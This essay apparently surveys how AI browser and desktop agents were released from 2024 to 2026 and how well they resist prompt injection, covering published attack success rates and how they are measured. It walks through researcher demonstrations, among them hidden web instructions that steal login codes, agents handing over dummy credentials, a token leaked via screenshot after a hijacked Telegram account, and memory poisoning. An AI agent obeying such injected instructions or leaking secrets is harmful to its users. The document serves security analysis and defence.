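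Anthropic opened its Claude for Chrome pilot to a limited group in August. The extension worked in the user's own Chrome, although Anthropic had advised in October 2024 that login information be kept away from Claude. According to Willison, users chose which sites Claude could visit and confirmed high-risk actions. A setting called autonomous mode removed the human from the loop, and Anthropic advised against using it. At launch, the company chose to publish an attack success rate that outsiders would not otherwise have known. With its new protections switched on, attacks on autonomous mode still worked in 11.2% of its tests, a rate Willison called catastrophic.

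### Atlas

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025, nineteen days after Comet became free. Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) presented it as an attempt to weaken Chrome's dominance of the browser market, and shares in Google's parent company were down 2.6% that afternoon. Mac users worldwide could use Atlas for free, but its agent was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

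OpenAI first released Operator to a small group of users, with a browser that started without their saved data. Nine months later, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the company invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Atlas's agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or open other programs on the computer, and it would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out, which kept it away from their accounts.

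OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that hidden instructions in a web page or email could lead the agent to steal data from sites where the user was logged in, and that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". The company left users to weigh the tradeoffs themselves.

A day after ChatGPT Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would devote substantial resources to making the agent fall for it. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes the post at length. Stuckey listed OpenAI's defences as testing by hired attackers, new training methods, overlapping safeguards, and a system for spotting and blocking new attacks quickly. He recommended the logged-out mode for any task that didn't need an account.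 For tasks that did, he thought the agent was best suited to narrow requests on very trusted sites. He considered filling a shopping cart generally safer than "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

Willison had complained that the launch post gave too little detail about prompt injection, and he welcomed Stuckey's candour. He also liked the rapid-response system, because OpenAI can watch for a new attack across all its users at once. But he thought it unfair to leave the choice of safe tasks and safe sites to ordinary people. When he tried the agent on GitHub and on a banking site, it carried on after he switched to another program, although Stuckey had written that it would pause on sensitive sites. (OpenAI had promised the pause only on specific sites, and his bank may not have been one of them.)

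Stuckey's public statement shows that he, as OpenAI's head of security, knew at the time of release that the problem had no solution. The launch can be explained without assuming that anyone at OpenAI misjudged the risk. The company decided that a partly defended agent, sold with a warning, was good enough to release.

Google, which had the most browser users to lose, moved later than its challengers. It brought an agent to Chrome itself in January 2026, first for paying subscribers in the United States. By then, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI says prompt injection is a lasting threat to AI browsers*, Google, Anthropic and Brave all described prompt injection as a sector-wide problem that required several layers of defence and continuous testing.

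### What the companies changed afterwards

On 22 December 2025, two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI went further than Stuckey had, writing in a post that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and comparing the problem to scams (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The company kept Atlas available. It had built an automated attacker to look for weaknesses, and it retrained the model behind the agent when the attacker found new kinds of attack.

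OpenAI eventually closed Atlas on 9 August 2026, but for other reasons. In *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, Stan (2026) describes the company combining its separate products into one desktop app and cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users that the new app would offer "a more capable browser experience", with downloads and support for logging in to accounts.

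Most of Atlas's users therefore still had an agent after losing the browser, and the replacement can do more. The agent in Atlas couldn't download files at launch. 9to5Mac reports that the new app handles downloads, autofill, password management and browser extensions, and it keeps its state between sessions. OpenAI's cloud browser also gained support for logins.

Anthropic widened access in stages. Its Chrome extension reached all paid plans on 18 December 2025, less than four months after the pilot opened, although Anthropic didn't call it generally available until the following August. It later let the extension use financial sites too. Perplexity, by contrast, added controls some time after Comet's launch. It made the assistant display its steps and ask the user before logging in to a site or completing a purchase, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards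 for Comet Assistant*. Operator had asked before purchases from its first day.

Over two years, all three companies released agents to more people, and OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their agents more access. When OpenAI withdrew a product, it moved that product's access to another. Safeguards also improved, so wider access doesn't by itself mean that users faced more danger. But no company waited for a fix before widening access, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI no longer expected one.

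### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent with perhaps the broadest access of all, came from an individual programmer rather than a large company. Peter Steinberger began it as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna and released it in November 2025 as open-source software, which anyone may download, run and alter. It has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI or elsewhere, and often give it orders through a messaging app such as Telegram.

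Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can read and write the user's files, search the web and run commands on the computer. People had it manage their inboxes, sort sales leads and make purchases. It spread fast in early 2026. The project recalls on its blog that "a lot of people screamed it was so insecure," but they used it anyway, and companies now run it in their businesses. The project concedes in the same post that nothing with tools, credentials and plugins is safe by default.

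OpenClaw's developers patched several critical flaws by late January, but attackers kept exploiting older versions and badly configured copies, according to Particle.news' *OpenClaw's Viral Rise Collides With Security Reality as SecureClaw Debuts*. The February blog post *OpenClaw security update* reports more than 40 vulnerabilities patched in sixteen days. In the same period, the project recruited as an adviser Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher who had exposed weaknesses in it.

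Attackers also used OpenClaw's skills, add-ons that teach the agent new tasks. In early 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc planted malicious ones on ClawHub, the marketplace where users get skills. The project arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check the marketplace, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported another batch in June, two of which stole data from Macs. Engineers at Trail of Bits also got a malicious skill past ClawHub's detector.

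*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, April 2026) describes tests of OpenClaw at Okta, a company that sells login and identity management. Kirk and Daly asked one agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The agent typed every credential it held into the email address field, including passwords, an API key and a GitHub access token. Nobody had attacked it or asked for the credentials. The agent ran on a small "uncensored" model, designed to work without the usual restrictions, so the result is a poor guide to mainstream models.

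Kirk and Daly ran another test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assumed that the owner had given OpenClaw full access to a Mac, and that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account the owner used to control the agent. The attacker asked the agent to fetch an access token but, for safety, not to post it in the chat. The agent praised the attacker's caution and displayed the token in a window on the Mac instead. The attacker then reset the agent, which wiped its memory of what it had just done, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent took a screenshot that showed the token and posted it to Telegram.

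That attack needed a stolen Telegram account and an owner who had given the agent access to everything, and Claude models often recognised hostile requests in the other tests. Still, the model couldn't remember the previous step, so no single step looked dangerous to it. The agent could also read its own settings file, where OpenClaw may keep secrets unencrypted. Kirk and Daly conclude that the surest protection is to limit what an agent receives, because it can't leak secrets it never had. Okta sells products for doing that, but the reasoning is still sound.

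Security stayed uneven as the software matured. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, was easier to install and added a store for credentials and a sandbox for untrusted code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, reports that the store did not encrypt its contents and the sandbox was off by default. The next month the project published the results of a Trail of Bits audit that OpenAI had arranged through a programme for open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and reports that the developers fixed all those they could act on. One lesson was that tasks already under way need fresh permission checks, so that access ends as soon as the user revokes it.

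### Large companies and OpenClaw

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, a little over a year after its staff had reportedly balked at Anthropic's looser approach. OpenClaw was to pass to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support, rather than to OpenAI itself.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had agents that could work on a user's own machine. Anthropic let its programming tool, Claude Code, take control of the user's computer that year. It blocked some apps by default, such as those for investment and trading, and trained the model to avoid risky operations. Briefly's *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* quotes the accompanying caution that "these safeguards are not absolute", and Anthropic recommended keeping sensitive data off the screen. OpenAI's July 2026 desktop app, with its logins and saved passwords, has many of the same capabilities.

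These products have access similar to OpenClaw's, but the companies weren't necessarily copying it. Anthropic had offered computer use to developers thirteen months before OpenClaw existed. The companies may have learned from OpenClaw that many people would accept the risk, which would have been useful to know after ChatGPT agent's disappointing year. Neither company has confirmed that OpenClaw affected its plans.

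### When no company holds a launch review

Before Operator's release, people at OpenAI tested the agent, chose its first users, decided which tasks it would refuse and set conditions for giving more people access. They could also have stopped the release. OpenClaw went from one programmer's experiment to public software without any such review. Once Steinberger had posted the code, each user decided what the agent could access, usually with much less information than a security team would have had.

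OpenAI ran Operator's monitor on its own computers, and in one case its staff improved the monitor within a day of discovering new attacks. An OpenClaw patch protects only those who install it, so attackers could keep using flaws that the developers had already fixed. OpenAI also switched off Atlas for everyone on a date it chose, but nobody can withdraw OpenClaw, because each copy will run for as long as its owner leaves it running.

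A company that sells an agent usually chooses the model inside it, but OpenClaw's users can choose any model, including the one that typed its credentials into the pie shop's form. The companies that supply the models still have some influence, because a well-trained model may refuse a dangerous request in any software, but a user annoyed by the refusal can switch to another model.

OpenClaw's developers argue that openness made the project safer more quickly, because anyone could inspect the code and report flaws. The pace of repairs in February supports their claim about speed. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the many flaws that were fixed had been in the software early users ran. The developers also still had to make some of the decisions a launch review would make, such as whether to turn the sandbox on by default. They left it off, and most users of any software keep the default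 settings.

OpenClaw also limits what companies could achieve by agreeing among themselves to wait. An agreement of the kind Askell and colleagues studied would not have bound Steinberger, who was building an experiment at home. If the large developers had all held back their agents in 2025, some of the people who wanted one might have turned to OpenClaw, which had fewer protections than Atlas or Claude for Chrome. It is hard to guess how many would have done so. OpenClaw took some technical skill to set up until version 2.0, and most ChatGPT subscribers had shown little interest even in an agent that required none.

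### The launches in order

| Launch | First users | Access at launch | Developer's warning at or near launch | What rivals had just done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (Anthropic), 22 October 2024 | Developers | Whatever computer the developer connected | Claude may obey commands in web pages; keep logins away from it | Google was preparing an agent for Chrome |
| Operator (OpenAI), 23 January 2025 | Subscribers at $200 a month | A separate cloud browser; the user logged in during the task | Prompt injection remains "an area of concern" | Google and Perplexity announced phone assistants that week |
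| Comet (Perplexity), 9 July 2025 | Subscribers at $200 a month and some of a waiting list | The user's logged-in browser | Not known | OpenAI had offered Operator since January |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI), July 2025 | Paying subscribers | A virtual computer with connections to other services | A system card discussed the risk | Perplexity launched Comet the same month |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic), August 2025 | A limited pilot group | The user's own Chrome, without financial sites | Anthropic published an attack success rate of 11.2% | Comet and ChatGPT agent came out in July |
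| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI), 21 October 2025 | All Mac users; the agent for paying subscribers | A browser with the user's logins, or a logged-out mode | Safeguards "will not stop every attack" | Perplexity made Comet free on 2 October |
| OpenClaw (Peter Steinberger), November 2025 | Anyone | Files, accounts and commands on the user's computer | Not known | OpenAI launched Atlas in October |
| Agent in Chrome (Google), January 2026 | Paying subscribers in the United States | The user's own Chrome | A problem for the whole sector that needs layered defences | OpenClaw was spreading |

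## What do security tests show, and who sees the results?

OpenAI warned that Atlas's safeguards would not stop every attack, without saying what share would succeed. Developers estimate that share by attacking their own agents. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches their goal. Published rates for browser agents fell steeply between January 2025 and July 2026, and in one test no attack succeeded. But most of these figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and small changes in how a company runs a test can change the result a lot.

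### How testers measure an attack

To imitate the attack on Comet described earlier, a tester could put a login code in a fake inbox and set up a web page with hidden instructions telling the agent to post the code. The tester would then ask the agent to summarise the page and check whether the code appeared in a public reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model the company released in July 2026, describes 129 environments for testing browser agents, each with a program that checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic kept only environments in which the agent always encounters the attack, so the results estimate how often an agent obeys an attack it encounters, but not how often it will encounter one.

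Testers usually run each scenario many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same page. A company could truthfully publish either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 100% if each success came in a different scenario, or 10% if all ten came in the same one.

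Some tests use a fixed list of attacks, usually ones that have worked before. This makes models easy to compare, but a model that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic warns that such lists can create "a false sense of security". Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack in response to how the agent behaves. For its coding and desktop tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated adaptive attacker from the AI security testing company Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic considers this harsher than real life, where attackers don't know the exact setup and every failed attempt could give them away.

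The tester must also choose whether to attack the model alone or the whole product with its safeguards running. Testing the model alone shows how well its training resists attacks, while testing the product better reflects what a user has, provided the user has the same safeguards switched on. Results also depend on the surface, meaning whether the agent is working in a browser, in code, on a desktop or through connected apps.

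### The first published figures

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI tested it on 31 scenarios that had each fooled an older version of the model. With no protection, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%.

It is hard to know how Operator would have done on other attacks. OpenAI had picked attacks known to work, so a typical hostile page would probably have succeeded less often. But the company also knew these cases while improving the model, and attackers could invent others. Staff who reviewed the remaining failures found only one truly concerning, and Operator's monitor caught it.

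In its own test, the monitor caught 76 of the 77 attacks that testers had devised and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms occurred at random, a 30-screen task would have had roughly a one in ten chance of triggering one. OpenAI had raised the share of attacks caught from 79% to 99% with a one-day repair after testers found new attacks. The 79% may be the better guide to how the monitor would handle an attack that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

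Anthropic reported the 11.2% rate for its Claude for Chrome pilot in August 2025. It published a different test that November, as it widened access. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts at each environment. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model, obeyed 8.0% of the attacks it encountered. The safeguards from the August launch lowered this only to 7.6%, but the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. On the three other models Anthropic tested, the improved safeguards cut the rate by at least 80%.

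So the pilot's users had relied on safeguards that barely slowed this attacker, and Anthropic replaced them before it gave many more people access. A developer that releases an agent mainly to learn would do the same. Anthropic said the improvements had informed its decision to expand, though it also wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

### Results by surface in 2026

The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports Anthropic's tests of several of its models on several surfaces. The models in the table had no safeguards and reasoned at length before acting. The first three columns of results give the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan.

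| Model | Coding (200 attempts per scenario) | Desktop (200 attempts per scenario) | Browser (10 attempts per scenario) | Gray Swan benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 5.9% |
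| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 2.6% |

Opus 5 was much harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in every setting tested, but the ranking of the other models depended on the setting. Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, yet attackers in the browser succeeded against it almost as often as against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had the worst Gray Swan result of the four and the best browser result. Reasoning at length made Opus 4.8 safer in coding, where the attack success rate without it was 17.44%, but less safe in the browser, where the rate without it was 17.8%. A good coding score could easily mislead a buyer who wants a browser agent.

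Anthropic repeated the browser test with auto mode, in which one safeguard scans content from web pages and other tools for injected instructions and another blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's rate fell from 29.7% to zero without any change to the model, so a browser user's safety can depend more on the safeguards than on which model they use.

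Users who don't turn on auto mode still have the incoming scan, but Anthropic published no browser result for that setup. In the desktop test, the scan alone reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 0.54% to 0.25%, and the attacker still succeeded in one scenario in 14. Anthropic doesn't state whether the people who wrote the browser attacks could adapt them to auto mode. If they practised only against the model, the result of zero is less impressive.

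Safeguards can also add a weakness. Anthropic's Claude Fable models pass some requests to a fallback model when a classifier flags possible misuse. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, an analysis of the Fable 5.1 system card, software blogger paddo (2026) notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. A user who chose Fable 5.1 for its security could be relying on a model they did not choose.

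### Comparing one company's agents with another's

Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a common test. It grew out of a public competition to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on that competition, and the paper's co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. For the benchmark, participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios, trying to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. The version Anthropic used contains 1,130 of their attacks, selected because they worked on many of the models.

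According to Anthropic, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI's cheaper models, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Among models not made by Anthropic, Muse Spark did best, at 16.5%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

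Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested Claude models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. If they did, the figures would understate Anthropic's lead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been one of the targets in the competition, so some of the attacks had already worked against it, and Anthropic advises against comparing Gemini's result directly with the others. The benchmark also uses a fixed list of attacks, a kind of test Anthropic itself warns about.

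OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 1,810 attacks, including some from April, and Sol's rate on it was a third higher than the one Anthropic had published. Relative to Sol, Opus 5 still looks harder to hijack, since its rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's results and Astra's was nearly a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. But the newer attacks might have raised Opus 5's rate too, and OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on.

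OpenAI's internal results are harder to interpret. The company built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and measured how often its hidden instructions worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, from figures OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Luna was by far the easiest to hijack, so a company choosing among the three for an agent that reads email would reach opposite conclusions depending on which test it used.

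Astra's rate in the GPT-Red test was 0.21%, about an eighteenth of Sol's. On the Gray Swan benchmark it was about a third of Sol's. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, which may partly explain the difference between the two results, since Astra had been trained against the same kind of attacker. In its tests of jailbreaks, where a user tries to get forbidden help from the model, OpenAI took half the attacks from an attacker it had kept out of training. The Astra card describes no such precaution for prompt injection.

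GPT-Red's results also cast doubt on tests that rely on human attackers. OpenAI found that GPT-Red could hijack GPT-5.1, an older model, in 84% of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, while people had managed 13%. In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. If that has changed, a benchmark of attacks found by people could be much easier to withstand than the attacks a well-equipped attacker will soon be able to produce. Criminals may not have anything as good as GPT-Red yet.

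### What repeated attempts do

A rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds small, but attackers can try again. If every attempt were independent, with the same chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others.

In Anthropic's desktop test of Opus 5, for example, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of the successes were in one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked, so an attacker would need around 13 tries on average to succeed. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios at least once.

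An earlier model followed the same pattern at higher rates. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 99% within 24 tries. Sol's rate in the Gray Swan figures also rose less than it would have with independent attempts, from 3.1% for one attempt to 20.0% for 15, rather than to 38%.

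Persistence therefore helps an attacker less than the simple formula suggests, unless the attacker has found a weak spot, when it helps a great deal. An attacker can also target many people at once because, as Anthropic points out, a single malicious web page can reach every agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read a page whose hidden instructions work 0.2% of the time, on average 200 of them would obey, whether or not the attempts are independent.

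The result of zero in Anthropic's browser test needs similar care. If attackers could break a share *p* of all such scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 randomly picked scenarios would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. The test therefore rules out a share above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would give a limit ten times lower, but the desktop results contradict that assumption.

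Even the 2.3% limit holds only if the 129 scenarios represent the attacks that users will face. Testers can draw a fair sample of the attacks they know about, but a real attacker will look for a situation they left out.

### Has anyone solved the problem?

In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Seven months later, The Decoder compared that admission with Anthropic's result of zero and suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers. It also noted that the result depended on auto mode.

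Both positions can be right. OpenAI was writing about whether any defence could be complete, and a run of 129 successes for the defence doesn't establish that. Models still have the weakness that David C described. But OpenAI compared the problem to scams, and people still use email and bank accounts because most scams fail and there are limits on what a victim can lose. An attack that almost never works is a much smaller problem than one that works a third of the time, even if nobody can promise that it will always fail.

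The security expert Bruce Schneier took a harsher view in August 2025, the month Anthropic's pilot began. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025), adding that most developers seemed to be pretending the problem wasn't there. That complaint is less fair to OpenAI and Anthropic now that they publish how often attacks succeed and invite outsiders to attack their models. But his main point is that no agent is guaranteed to be secure, and the later gains don't change that, because Anthropic has shown that its safeguards stopped a particular set of attacks, not that they will stop the next one. By that standard, general-purpose agents may never be secure. Most people deciding whether to connect an inbox would find it more useful to know how likely an attack is to work and what an attacker could take.

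An attack success rate also doesn't measure accidents. OpenAI tested Astra in mock workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task could be finished safely, and no attacker was involved. Even with its usual instructions on when to ask the user first, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.0% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Sol. Astra disclosed data in 4.5% of the cases that tested for leaks. OpenAI designed these tasks to cause mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower.

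### Who publishes the results

For most agents, the public has no test results. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* covers 30 widely used or commercially important agents as of 31 December 2025. The developers of 25 had published no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety tests of the agent's behaviour: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Comet and Atlas are not among those four, although both could work in a user's logged-in browser.

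The index used only public information and involved no new tests. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and only four sent substantive comments. A developer could have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them only to large customers. Even so, an individual subscriber comparing agents at the end of 2025 would have had very little information about their security testing.

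The large laboratories publish more, but not all the same things. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only Anthropic had published how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts or how they differ with safeguards on and off. Outsiders can sometimes fill a gap. Promptfoo, a security testing company, found that jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over longer conversations. OpenAI's system card did not include this kind of figure.

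OpenAI has since disclosed more. Its Astra card gives Gray Swan results for one, ten and 15 attempts, but doesn't break them down into browser, desktop and coding, as Anthropic does for its own tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card at length, still found much missing from OpenAI's. In *GPT-5.6*, he calls that model's card "a light read" compared with Anthropic's.

The timing of publication affects who can use security results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, but the company added the GPT-Red results on 3 August, so anyone who chose an agent between those dates did not have them. In late November, the recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included documents for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber but none for GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest flagship. Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 does have a section on prompt injection, which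 Mowshowitz (2026) covers in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Companies also drop tests that have become too easy. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near the best possible score, and OpenAI stopped reporting two of its own tests for the same reason. An easy test can't separate good models from better ones, so replacing it is reasonable. But each replacement ends a series of comparable results, so nobody can trace a single trend from Operator's 23% to Opus 5's zero.

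### Do developers compete on security scores?

Published scores could ease the lemons problem by letting buyers compare security, and by 2026 the companies had begun to treat them as a selling point. Anthropic highlighted the model's record result on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark in the summary of its Mythos 5 card. In the Opus 5 card, it calculated how many times easier its rivals' models were to attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists stronger resistance to prompt injection among the most important facts about the launch.

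The timing of the 2026 publications also looks competitive. On 24 July Anthropic published a rate for Sol ten times as high as the one for its own new model. Ten days later OpenAI added its GPT-Red results to Sol's card, and in September it reported a much better Gray Swan score for Astra. OpenAI may have planned both before Anthropic's card came out, since GPT-Red must have taken time to build, but Anthropic's unflattering figure gave it an obvious reason to publish better ones.

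Competition of this kind could make agents safer, because developers could gain customers by improving security. The drops from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Sol to Astra came while the companies were publishing comparable figures. But models were also improving at most other things, so it's hard to say how much publishing the figures contributed.

A company that competes on scores can choose which ones to show. The summary of Mythos 5's card included its record Gray Swan result but not its 29.7% failure rate in the browser without safeguards, which Anthropic published in July in the card for Opus 5. OpenAI compared Astra only with its own earlier model, and its launch overview gives no prompt-injection figures. Buyers would learn more if an outside body tested every company's product on the same attacks, with the safeguards customers get. Gray Swan could do this, but it works with the companies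 whose models it ranks, a conflict of interest like the one Anderson described. Nothing published so far establishes that customers pick an agent by its score.

Better scores haven't obviously made developers wait, either. Anthropic used to report the results of a live bug bounty, in which people attack the latest model and earn money for finding weaknesses. This is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks because participants can adapt to the model. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it was still setting up that model's bounty and promised to add the results to the card later.

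## What attacks and losses have followed release?

Since release, researchers have hijacked many of the best-known agents, mostly using test accounts and dummy secrets. Attack success rates don't measure how many people have lost anything. Agents have also leaked passwords by mistake, with no attacker involved. In the Salesloft and Vercel breaches, which caused the best-documented losses to real customers, thieves broke into companies that sold AI tools and took the access tokens stored there. Neither hijacked agents nor accidental leaks caused those losses.

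### Demonstrations by researchers

Sixteen days after Perplexity began selling Comet, Brave found the attack that used a Reddit comment to steal a login code. Chaikin and Sahib reported it to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity issued a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published its findings a week later, tested Comet again, and found that this kind of attack still worked. Brave was developing a rival agent and could gain from bad publicity for Comet, but Perplexity's attempts at a fix suggest that the flaw was real.

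Perplexity was less receptive to some other reports. According to PPC Land, Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" in an attack that used a malicious link to extract data from the assistant's memory. On 1 October Brave found that Comet was also vulnerable through its screenshot feature, and Perplexity made the browser free to everyone the next day. OpenAI seems to have paid more attention, since Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that it followed several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas.

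In June 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security, published a test of Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers. Its researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. The last step was to copy some text, which was login credentials in the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code. All six agents copied the credentials and handed them over. The credentials were dummies, and a user would first have to ask the agent to play a stranger's game, so the test is better evidence that agents will hand over credentials than of how often users will lose them this way.

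The vendors' responses differed. OpenAI fixed the problem, though LayerX doesn't give the date. Perplexity closed the report without acting, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). The three smaller companies never answered. LayerX told Anthropic about the flaw five months before the test became public, and Anthropic tried a patch that LayerX says failed.

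The following month, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days. One team, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The attacking extension faked a click on one of Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but it ran silently for anyone who had turned approvals off.

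Manifold reported this on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying that an earlier one covered the same weakness and "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of the extension and found the flaw still there on 14 July, 54 days after the report. Because the bug was in the extension, the attack worked whichever Claude model the user had chosen, and a model with a better score for resisting prompt injection would not have prevented it.

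Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a security vendor's monthly digest, lists the subjects of Constantin's article as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connections to other services, poisoned memory, and forged clicks in a browser extension. The forged clicks sound like Manifold's attack again. The memory attack, GhostWriter, puts hostile text into an agent's memory during one task, and the text takes effect in a later one. Pal (2026), in *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory*, describes it as planting false memories that steer what the agent does on its own. A user watching the later task sees no hostile page. The researchers tried GhostWriter on five agents and four models.

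*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, another paper from July 2026, describes attacks that disguise hostile text as trusted data, such as a label recording where a message came from. These attacks may be harder for existing defences to stop, because a filter that looks for injected instructions may find none. The researchers made browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, click where an attacker wanted, and got coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to run an attacker's code.

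Three days after Constantin's article, the security company Zenity announced a flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, a product for businesses. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) explains that one click on a link could create a new agent inside the victim's company, with the employee's access and no approvals. According to The Decoder, the attack worked only if the employee was logged in and had connected at least one service, such as Gmail, Slack or Google Drive. ThreatCluster's *AgentForger* (2026) reports that OpenAI patched the flaw within four days of disclosure.

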